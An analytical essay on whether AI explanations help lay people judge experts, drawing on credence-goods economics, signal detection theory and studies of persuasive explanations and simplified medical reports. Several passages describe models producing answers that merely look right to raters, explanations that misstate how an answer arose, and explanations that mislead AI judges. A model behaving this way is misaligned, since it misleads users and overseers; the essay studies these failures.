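# Do AI explanations really narrow the gap between experts and lay people?

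## What an expert–lay information gap is and how AI might close it

An expert–lay information gap is the difference between what a professional and a client know about the client's case, including the client's inability to judge the professional's work. It exists wherever people pay for advice, including in medicine, law, finance and car repair. Anyone with a phone can now paste a scan report or a contract into an AI chatbot and get a plain-language explanation, often for free. This has raised hopes that the gap will shrink, but whether it does depends on which part of the gap the explanations address.

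Suppose a scan of a patient's painful knee shows a torn meniscus (a pad of cartilage between the thigh bone and the shin bone), and her surgeon recommends an operation. The surgeon knows, or ought to know, how often tears like this cause pain, how patients do with exercise instead, and what the clinic earns from operating. The patient knows that her knee hurts, but she doesn't know any of this. If the knee is fine three months after the operation, she still can't tell whether she needed it, because the knee might have recovered anyway. If it still hurts, she can't conclude that the advice was bad, because the operation may have been a reasonable choice that didn't work.

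### Services the buyer cannot judge

Economists usually introduce hidden quality with the used-car market in Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, where sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Good and bad cars then sell at one price, so the owners of good cars tend to keep them. In Akerlof's worked example, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so a sale at any price in between would leave both better off. But at a price p (anything up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, less than the price. Raising the price only widens this gap, so no car sells. When Akerlof instead made both sides equally ignorant of each car's quality, cars sold at a price between 1 and 1.5, which shows that the damage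 came from the difference in knowledge.

The knee operation is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A car owner, by contrast, learns about the car by driving it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give wine as an example of a good whose quality people discover by consuming it, and clothes as one whose quality they can inspect beforehand. The category of credence goods goes back to Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, who had repair services in mind as the typical case. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives examples of why neither a good nor a bad outcome reveals the quality of the service. A patient who lost a healthy appendix gets on as well as one who lost a diseased one, and a wisdom tooth may start to ache although it was in perfect condition at the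 last check-up.

Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, pointed out that patients can't simply buy the information they lack, because a buyer who knew enough to value it would already have it. Experience doesn't help much, because nobody has the same severe illness often enough to learn from it. Arrow also distinguished medicine from other purchases by the kind of ignorance involved. Buyers of almost anything know less than the producer about how it is made, which is harmless, but patients also don't know what will follow from the purchase. A chatbot can therefore explain clearly how a surgeon trims a meniscus without bringing the patient any closer to knowing what the trimming will do for her. In Arrow's account, trust, licensing and the expectation that doctors' advice will be free of self-interest are partly society's attempts to make up for what the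 market can't supply.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three problems that can arise when that trust fails. In undertreatment, the customer needs an expensive intervention but gets a cheap, insufficient one. In overtreatment, the customer gets an expensive intervention when a cheap one would have been enough. In overcharging, the customer needs and gets a cheap intervention but pays for an expensive one.

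A dishonest expert's choice among these depends on what the customer can see. Suppose a garage gets paid only if the car runs afterwards, and the customer can't observe the repair. The garage has no reason to do too little or too much, since it can do the small job and bill for the big one. If the customer asks for the replaced part, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do, so the profitable fraud is to replace parts that were fine. Using a chatbot to check a patient's bill against the record of her operation is a bit like asking for the old part. It would catch a charge for something the surgeon never did, but it wouldn't show whether she needed the operation.

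Dulleck and Kerschbamer also showed, in a formal model, that prices alone can keep experts honest, but only under demanding conditions. Customers must be alike, diagnosis and treatment must be much cheaper together than apart, and customers must either be able to verify the treatment or be legally protected against getting too little of it. Cheap AI diagnosis would separate diagnosis from treatment, so the result doesn't automatically apply when people use chatbots.

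There is some evidence that knowledge protects people. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. That fits the theory, though doctors' families may also differ in health, habits and access to frank medical advice. Even if knowledge explains the whole difference, having someone with a medical education in the household provides much more knowledge than an explanation of one scan.

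### How a novice can choose between experts

If the patient sees a second surgeon and the two disagree, she has to decide which one to believe. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson generally can't check an expert's view, because she hasn't done the inquiry behind it, isn't competent to do it, can't assess the evidence and may not even follow how the evidence supports the conclusion. But she can have good reason to believe that the surgeon has good reasons, and Hardwig thought this enough to make her belief rational. He thought it would be less rational to insist on thinking for herself about everything, because her beliefs would be cruder and less tested. Asking other doctors about the surgeon is sensible, but it only spreads her reliance over more experts. Hardwig advised patients with conflicting medical opinions not to make their own diagnosis, even if they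 first "read up some", which a chatbot makes easy.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, interests and biases, and track records. Arguments are the hardest to use, since much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman allowed that quick and smooth replies might hint at mastery, but he called them problematic indicators because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too.

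The number of people who agree can also mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Similarly, a patient who asks one chatbot the same question five times, or asks five chatbots that learned from much the same text, gets far fewer than five independent opinions. Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors.

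Goldman thought track records were the most promising way for novices to identify experts. In 2000, an ordinary person could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check it by looking up. If a forecaster keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that the forecaster must know something about eclipses, without becoming an astronomer. Goldman extended the idea to repairs and medicine, where novices can see that a treatment has worked.

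A knee's recovery after surgery is evidence that the surgeon can operate, but poor evidence that the patient needed the operation. With credence goods such as surgery, a single customer may never find out whether the expert's advice was right. Researchers can learn more by following many patients. They can also test an AI model on thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody does with surgeons, so a chatbot's track record may be easier to assess. But a test score is only indirect evidence about whether the chatbot is right about a particular patient's knee.

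### What a language model is

These chatbots run on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It picks a fragment, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers set the program's billions of internal numbers by training it to predict a huge body of existing text. They then train it further on answers that people rated highly and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. Many chatbots can also search the web and work through a problem in writing before they answer.

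This makes the systems right very often, because true and relevant statements are frequently the best continuation of a question. But prediction alone rewards text that resembles a correct answer, and later training corrects this most reliably where somebody can check the result. Where raters can't tell whether an answer is right, training may favour what looks right to them. Fluency is therefore almost no guide to accuracy. A system can state a wrong dose as fluently as the right one, which makes Goldman's warning about smooth talkers more pressing here than it was for witnesses.

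An explanation may also fail to describe how the AI reached its answer. If the patient asks why the chatbot recommended exercise before surgery, the program generates more text in the same way as before, without consulting a record of its earlier computation. The reasons it gives may be medically sound, but the recommendation might have been influenced by something else, such as a remark in her question about hating hospitals. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering does affect the answer, but it may not include everything that influenced the result. Surgeons can also rationalise their recommendations. Even by reading an explanation carefully, a lay user may be unable to tell whether it is correct or whether it describes how the answer came about.

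### Understanding, checking, confidence and choice

People who claim that AI informs patients or consumers may mean different things. The tool might improve a person's understanding of a text. It might improve her verification of claims, meaning that she tells correct ones from incorrect ones better than chance, by her own judgment or by a check she can carry out. It might improve her calibration, the match between how confident she is and how often she is right. Or it might improve her final decision. The knee patient shows how a person can gain some of these without the others.

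Suppose the chatbot rewrites her scan report and she can now explain to her sister what a meniscus is and where hers has torn. She has understood the report. She has no better idea whether the tear causes her pain, she is as sure of the surgeon as before, and she books the same operation. (She may also feel that she understands more than a test would show, an illusion of understanding.)

Or suppose the chatbot points her to one line in the report without making the report any easier to understand. The tear is partial in that line but complete in the surgeon's letter. She can now catch a false claim by comparing two words, but she still doesn't know what either implies for treatment and may well go ahead with the operation.

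Calibration can improve with less than that. If she was certain that the operation would end her pain, and learns that it does so for about seven in ten patients like her (an invented figure), she can lower her confidence to 70%. Her confidence then matches the success rate, though she still can't tell which patients the operation will fail to help.

Finally, she might skip all of this, ask the chatbot what to do, and follow its advice to try exercise first. If the advice is good, she will have made a good decision without understanding or checking anything.

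That last case is deference, which means accepting a claim because of its source, without checking it. A hypothetical example shows why we need to separate it from verification. Suppose lay users choose the right treatment in 60 cases out of 100 on their own, and a model is right in 90. A user who always follows the model goes from 60 right choices to 90, which is a large gain, but she accepts the ten wrong answers as readily as the right ones. Measures of verification compare how often users accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones, and for her the difference is zero. If the company switches to a model that is right in only 50 cases, she will do worse than she would alone, and with a credence good she may never find out from experience.

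Deference can still be reasonable, and Hardwig's argument for it applies about as well to a reliable model as to a reliable surgeon. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, grants that novices are very unlikely to settle an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves. But deference is only as good as the grounds for trusting the source, and deferring to a model moves the patient's dependence from the surgeon to the machine without reducing it. Researchers on scalable oversight face the same difficulty when they look for ways to let people supervise AI systems on tasks those people could not do or judge unaided.

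### The case for "smart readers" and the case against

The best-developed optimistic argument comes from contract law. Hardly anyone reads the terms they accept online. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, a 2022 essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher propose a "smart reader", a language model that turns a contract into something short and simple. Their longer article, *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, adds that such a tool could adapt the explanation to the reader, interpret particular terms and rank contracts by quality. The ranking may be the most interesting part economically, because a buyer who can see that a competitor offers better terms has the information about quality that Akerlof's buyers lacked before a purchase.

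The essay includes a real demonstration with GPT-3, a 2020 model that newer ones have long since overtaken. GPT-3 was given a clause on governing law from a tablet's licence agreement. Its summary correctly said that Californian law applies, with an exception for people in the UK, and a further click produced a clear account of what happens if a court strikes out part of the licence. The summary left out that the licence excludes the United Nations convention on international sales. That convention generally doesn't cover goods bought for personal use, so the omission probably didn't affect the buyer. But the buyer would need to compare the summary with the original to notice the omission, and would need some legal knowledge to see that it was harmless.

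Arbel and Becher then tested newer models in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2025), including GPT-4 and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. One version of their abstract reports that the models shortened contracts by 66.9%, cut reading time by nearly 15 minutes, and brought college-level prose down to a fifth-grade level. Another version, posted by Public Citizen, gives a reduction of 49%. The simplified texts contained important errors. According to a summary on Arbel's website, a simplified Netflix clause said that payments are non-refundable but left out the original's qualifier, "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". This omission would mislead customers whose local law grants a refund.

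Arbel and Becher accept that smart readers can't replace a lawyer. Their case rests on small transactions in which nobody would hire one, so the alternative to a slightly wrong summary is usually no reading at all. That seems right, although they measured the texts, not what consumers understood or did. They also warn that firms could draft contracts to fool the software, and that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too early.

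Sceptics accept that AI makes explanations easier to get, but argue that the difficulty may shift to evaluating what the model produces. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) make this argument about finance in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*. In the October 2025 draft, they gave GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings announcements from 1,000 companies and asked, in simple language, for a forecast of earnings per share a year ahead and a confidence score. The forecasts got worse for announcements after April 2023, when the model's training data ended, but the confidence scores did not systematically fall. A lay investor relying on those scores would not have noticed that the forecasts had got worse.

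Higher confidence scores did go with better reasoning, and Li and colleagues combined the scores with other signs into a rating that tracked accuracy. One sign was how closely the financial metrics the model picked out matched those that professional analysts emphasise. Forecast errors were 16.8% lower when the match was one standard deviation closer. But a lay investor would have to know what analysts emphasise to use this sign. The model is also old now, as is GPT-4o, which gave similar results, and web search can supply newer facts than the training data contain. Li and colleagues tested forecasts, not investors, so we can't tell from their data how well lay users evaluate a model's output.

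## How to tell whether an explanation informs or only persuades

To measure how well lay users judge AI answers, researchers need questions with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. Suppose a patient reads 100 AI answers to medical questions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones as correct. Her hit rate, the share of right answers she accepts, is 60/80, or 75%. Her false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 10/20, or 50%. She accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so she has some ability to tell them apart.

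Two other common figures depend on the AI as well as on her. False trust is the share of the answers she accepts that are wrong, which is 10 out of 70, or about 14%. Accuracy is the share of all her judgments that are correct, which is 70% because she rightly accepted 60 answers and rightly rejected 10. If the developer improves the model until it is right 95 times out of 100, and her hit rate and false acceptance rate stay the same, her false trust falls to about 3% although she is no better at judging. A neighbour who accepts all 100 of the original answers without reading them has an accuracy of 80%, ten points higher than hers.

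Agreement with the AI is an even worse guide. The patient agreed with it 70 times, but so would someone who accepted 50 of the right answers and all 20 of the wrong ones, and that person would do worse than chance at spotting errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the same objection to using agreement alone. Some experimenters ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch to the AI's, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this describes reliance without showing whether it was appropriate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a more useful count, which separates switches that correct a mistake from switches that introduce one. That requires a first answer, though, which a patient looking at her scan report often doesn't have.

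One problem with ratings of satisfaction or trust is that people can give an explanation full marks without reading it. Ratings can also change a lot while performance barely changes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer follow-up questions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they could read the model's explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

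### Separating judgment from willingness to accept

A higher hit rate doesn't prove much by itself, because anyone can raise it by accepting more answers. Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory* using memory for faces. When the theory is applied to AI answers, each answer seems more or less convincing to the reader. Right answers seem somewhat more convincing on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. The reader accepts any answer that seems convincing enough to pass a cut-off she sets.

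Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from right answers and the average from wrong ones, in standard deviations. It is zero if she can't tell them apart at all. Response bias, written c, is the position of her cut-off. It is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the two averages and negative when she leans towards accepting. With hit rate h and false acceptance rate f, the formulas are:

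d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, which may be only roughly true.

In Wixted's example, one person recognises 84% of the faces she has seen before and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. Another, more eager to say yes, recognises 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. Both tell old faces from new about equally well (d′ is about 2 for each). They differ only in bias, which is 0 for the cautious person and about −1 for the eager one. Yet on a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, the cautious person scores 84% and the eager one 74%, which makes the cautious person's memory look better.

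*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who have to catch a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory gives a fairly clean test for explanations. One that informs should raise sensitivity (d′), while one that only persuades should make the response criterion (c) more negative and leave d′ unchanged.

Explanations can persuade AI judges almost without informing them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation from GPT-5.4 mini. With a plain explanation, the judges accepted more correct answers on average (87.4%, up from 76.7%), but also more wrong ones (70.3%, up from 57.6%). Bias moved by 0.39 towards acceptance, while average d′, which measures the ability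 to tell correct answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so looking only at accuracy would miss most of the damage. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. These results don't show whether lay people respond in the same way.

### An experiment with exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested AI explanations on high school graduates recruited online. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem or check the answer themselves. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for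 each correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025 that newer ones have long since overtaken. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering
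- the answer with a short summary of the trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

Palod and colleagues report accuracy and hit rates, and the false acceptance rates follow from those. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of h and 1 − f, which gives f = 1 + h − 2 × accuracy. For the arguments for and against, that is 1 + 0.677 − 1.208 = 0.469, or about 47%. The table gives the same calculation for every condition, along with d′ and c for each group as a whole. (Eight judgments per person are far too few to estimate them individually.)

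| What people saw | Accuracy | Hit rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

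Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Some evidence supports the claim that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of answers, compared with 64.5% for those who saw a trace and 66.0% for those who saw a one-sided explanation. Bias also moved towards acceptance by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both the trace and one-sided explanation groups.

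The "not informative" half of the claim doesn't fit the numbers. If traces only persuaded, the hit rate and the false acceptance rate should have risen together, but the hit rate rose by 15 points and the false acceptance rate by about two. Palod and colleagues also report false acceptance directly, in figures that differ slightly from those in the table: 54.2% with the answer alone and 54.0% with a trace. The trace group has the highest d′ of the five groups and ties for the highest accuracy. Even the one-sided explanation, which did raise false acceptance, has a higher d′ than the answer alone.

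The paper's claim about false trust has a similar problem. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer only. But in their results, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for arguments for and against. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That may well be the reason, but if so, the explanations supplied something the participants lacked.

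The experiment was too small to establish that traces inform people. With about 200 judgments per condition, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 3.5 points for each accuracy figure and about five points for the difference between two conditions. The largest difference in accuracy, between 53.8% and 60.4%, is about 1.3 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The difference in false acceptance that favors the arguments for and against, 47% compared with 53%, is less than one standard error. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since judgments by the same person, or about the same four shared problems, aren't independent. The 15-point rise in the hit rate is the firmest result in the table, but better judgment and greater willingness to accept could both have contributed to it.

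An argument against an answer may also teach the reader nothing about it. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer consisted of mistakes somebody could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether R1 made that mistake.

The ratings in this experiment would have been a poor basis for choosing an explanation. After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the fact, but for only 56.5% of the traces, which R1 had produced on the way to its answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but their judgments were right more often when they didn't (66.7% versus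 55.8%). Some people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Even so, a developer who chose the explanation with the best ratings would have picked the one-sided kind, which led to more false acceptance than any other.

Participants' own knowledge also mattered. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, which is the closest case to a patient with a scan report, their accuracy was 46.7% with only the answer, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with a trace. These figures come from smaller subgroups and are noisier, but they give no more support to the idea that traces merely persuade.

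*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to 16 experimental conditions with explanations, mostly from older and simpler AI systems, and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations of answers to law school admission questions made people more likely to agree with right answers and to recover from wrong ones, so the effect probably depends on the task.

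### When judging beats following the model

Even people who can tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree may do better by not trying. If a model is right with probability a, someone who accepts everything is right a share a of the time. Someone who judges each answer is right when she accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one, so her accuracy is:

a·h + (1 − a)(1 − f)

Judging beats accepting everything when the errors she catches, (1 − a)(1 − f), outnumber the right answers she throws away, a(1 − h). The two are equal when:

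a = (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − h)]

For the arguments for and against, the break-even point is 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.323), or about 62%. If the model is right more often than that, people would be more accurate accepting every answer than judging each one. In the experiment the model was right half the time, so judging raised accuracy from 50% to 60.4%. If the model were right 90% of the time and people judged just as they did before, their accuracy would be about 66%, compared with 90% if they accepted everything. The break-even point is about 65% for the reasoning trace and 54% for the answer alone. Many current models are well above all three break-even points on ordinary questions.

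Meehl and Rosen (1955) raised essentially this problem for psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. A test that does better than guessing can still lead to more mistakes than giving everyone the most common diagnosis.

If anything, the comparison overstates how well judging works, because it counts a correct rejection as a full success. Rejecting a wrong answer reveals the right one when a question has only two possible answers, but a patient who correctly rejects a chatbot's explanation of her knee pain still doesn't know what causes it.

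Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 real decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, fake news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. Each decision had two options, so when a person, in some cases a doctor, disagreed with the AI, one of them was right. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They were too sceptical, because the AI was right in more of these disagreements than they were (21% of all cases, compared with 13%). If they had always followed it when they disagreed, they would have been right in about 62% of those cases instead of about 52%.

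Berger and colleagues instead recommend having a person and the AI answer independently, with a second person breaking any tie. This beat showing people the AI's advice by about 4.5 points on average, but it works less well when people are close to guessing, as they were with fake hotel reviews. There the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51% of the time, so people would have gained most by taking more of the AI's advice.

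A person can reason well and still accept a wrong answer. If she can't tell which one of ten answers is wrong, accepting all ten is her best choice, although researchers will count the wrong one as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following their own judgment. It then divides the distance from the best achievable result into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and one from following it in the wrong cases. Better information about the model's accuracy could reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second, people have to get better at telling which answers are wrong.

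### When one kind of error costs more

The 62% figure applies only when all mistakes are equally bad, and in medicine, law and finance they rarely are. Suppose a chatbot suggests a dose of a medicine, and accepting a wrong dose does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one and phoning a pharmacist unnecessarily. With the same hit rate and false acceptance rate as before, judging each suggestion does less harm than accepting them all until the model is right about 94% of the time.

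But rejecting everything is now a serious option too. If the model is right less than about 87% of the time, the patient would do better to phone the pharmacist about every dose. Her own judgment is only worth using when the model's accuracy is between 87% and 94%. (If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the range would be about 41% to 62%.) High stakes therefore mostly increase the value of a reliable check, and don't make weak judgment much more useful.

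Rejecting correct advice can also do more harm than accepting wrong advice. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital, ignoring it may be far worse than making an unnecessary trip. If rejecting correct advice does ten times the harm of accepting wrong advice, accepting everything is the best policy once the model is right about 14% of the time. In signal detection theory, the best cut-off depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains for people who work with automated warnings.

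### Why trials with half the answers wrong may mislead

h and f will probably change as the model gets better, although all these break-even points assume they stay the same. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same pattern in breast screening, where readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data also missed fewer targets, but raised more false alarms, as targets became more common.

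For a lay user of a good model, wrong answers are the rare targets. Reading an explanation is a different task from these, but if the pattern carries over, people will catch a smaller share of errors in daily use than they did in the experiment, and will reject fewer right answers. Suppose the people who saw arguments for and against got used to a model that is right 90% of the time, and moved their cut-off until they accepted 90% of its right answers. If their d′ stayed at 0.54, their accuracy would rise from 66% to 83%, but the share of errors they caught would fall from 53% to about 23%. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best cut-off for such a model at that d′ would accept nearly every answer.

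A trial in which half the answers are wrong can therefore rank explanations in the wrong order for an accurate model. In the exam experiment, the trace and the arguments for and against tied at 60.4%. If the model were right 90% of the time and the hit and false acceptance rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 73% with the trace and 66% with the arguments for and against. Even the one-sided explanation would do better than the arguments for and against, at about 72%. The ranking of Wixted's two people would also reverse. If 90% of the faces were old ones, the eager person would be right 93% of the time and the cautious one still 84%. The eager person would even beat the 90% they would get by saying "old" to every face, but that takes a d′ of about 2, more than three times what any group achieved on the exam problems.

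Palod and colleagues had a good reason for using so many wrong answers. With a nearly perfect model, people who trust everything are almost always right, so every explanation seems to work. Such a model would also make false acceptance hard to measure. If the model had been right 95% of the time, the 200 answers in each condition would have included about ten wrong ones, and the false acceptance rate would have had a standard error of about 16 points. Reducing that to five points would take about 100 wrong answers per condition, which at eight answers per person means about 250 people instead of 25.

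## Whether plain-language versions of expert documents are understood

The simplest use of AI explanations is to rewrite a document that an expert has already written. The knee patient, for example, pastes in her scan report and asks for plain English. The model doesn't have to diagnose her knee, and anyone with the right training can compare its version with the original. Researchers can also test understanding fairly directly, by asking the same questions of people who read one version or the other.

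### How rewriting changes a document

A model simplifying an expert document can replace a technical term with an everyday word, which may erase a distinction that matters, or keep the term and add a definition, which makes the text longer and introduces a claim the expert never made. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the simplified reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions, explanations and analogies.

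A plain-language rewrite can easily distort hedges and numbers without anyone noticing. A radiologist who writes that a shadow is "consistent with" a tumour means that the image fits a tumour but doesn't prove one. A rewrite may turn this into "the scan shows a tumour". Spots of 4 mm and 8 mm in a lung may both become "a small spot", although a doctor might follow them up differently. A model can also drop a qualifier, as happened with the Netflix clause in Arbel and Becher's tests.

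Even a system designed to preserve meaning can change it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Google on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. Other Gemini models scored its rewrites for readability and for lost, added or distorted claims, and the researchers used the scores to improve its instructions over 824 rounds. One text was about a disease that combines lung scarring with emphysema. The original described the disease as "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors identify it more often, but the rewrite described it as "becoming more common". A "lack of specific treatment options" became "limited treatment options", which may give a patient slightly more hope.

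Pressure to make a text simpler or more personal seems to make such changes more likely. *FactPICO* (2024) found a trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy in medical summaries by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca, all models from 2023. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, found something similar with the much newer GPT-5.2 when they had it summarise medical research for particular readers. Without any information about the reader, 97.6% of the simplified claims had support in the original abstract. The figure fell to 95.2% when the model received a profile of the reader, and to 92.3% when the profile took the form of a first-person life story. (GPT-5.2 also did the scoring, which medical annotators checked.)

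### Medical texts, tested with questions

The largest gains in tested understanding come from a study at a German university hospital. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 4.0 in late 2024 to rewrite five medical documents for a reading age of 11 or 12. Each of 576 patients without medical training read one document, original or simplified, and 439 completed multiple-choice questions about it. Those who read a simplified version answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for those who read an original.

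| Document | Original | Simplified | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 61.8% | 88.7% | 26.9 |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% | 26.6 |
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% | 19.1 |
| Surgical report | 75.2% | 92.9% | 17.7 |
| Pathology report | 51.3% | 61.2% | 9.9 |

The gain for the pathology report, a laboratory doctor's description of a tissue sample, was not statistically significant, but simplification may still help with such reports. With only about 300 answers, the 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly −1 to 21 points, so a gain of 20 points fits the data about as well as no gain. However, people who read the simplified version still got 39% of the questions wrong, about the same share as readers of the original documents did on average. The study also used only one document of each type, and another pathology report might have been easier.

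A newer model produced a much smaller gain. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) recruited 803 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to read either a brain MRI report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. On a quiz about the report, people who read the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7 on average and the others 5.61, a difference of about 2.4 percentage points. Even this small gain is a little uncertain, because the paper's rank-based test gives p = 0.007 but an ordinary t-test on the published averages gives about 0.09.

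The difference between the two trials probably comes more from the readers and the questions than from the models. People who read the original brain report got 80% of the quiz right, compared with 54% for the original MRI report in Germany, so simplification had less room to improve scores. More than nine in ten of the online participants had a degree, and one in ten had a health-related degree, so some weren't lay people.

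Guidroz and colleagues found the same pattern within one large experiment. They had 4,563 people read short texts on subjects in which they had no background, either in the original or as simplified by the team's Gemini system. The simplified versions tended to help most on the questions that readers of the originals found hardest. Accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical research articles, but only from 44.3% to 48.2% across all six subjects. Readers of the simplified texts still got more than half the questions wrong, even though they could look at the text while answering. Many may have been hurrying, since they were paid survey-takers with no personal interest in the subject, and a patient reading about her own illness would presumably try harder.

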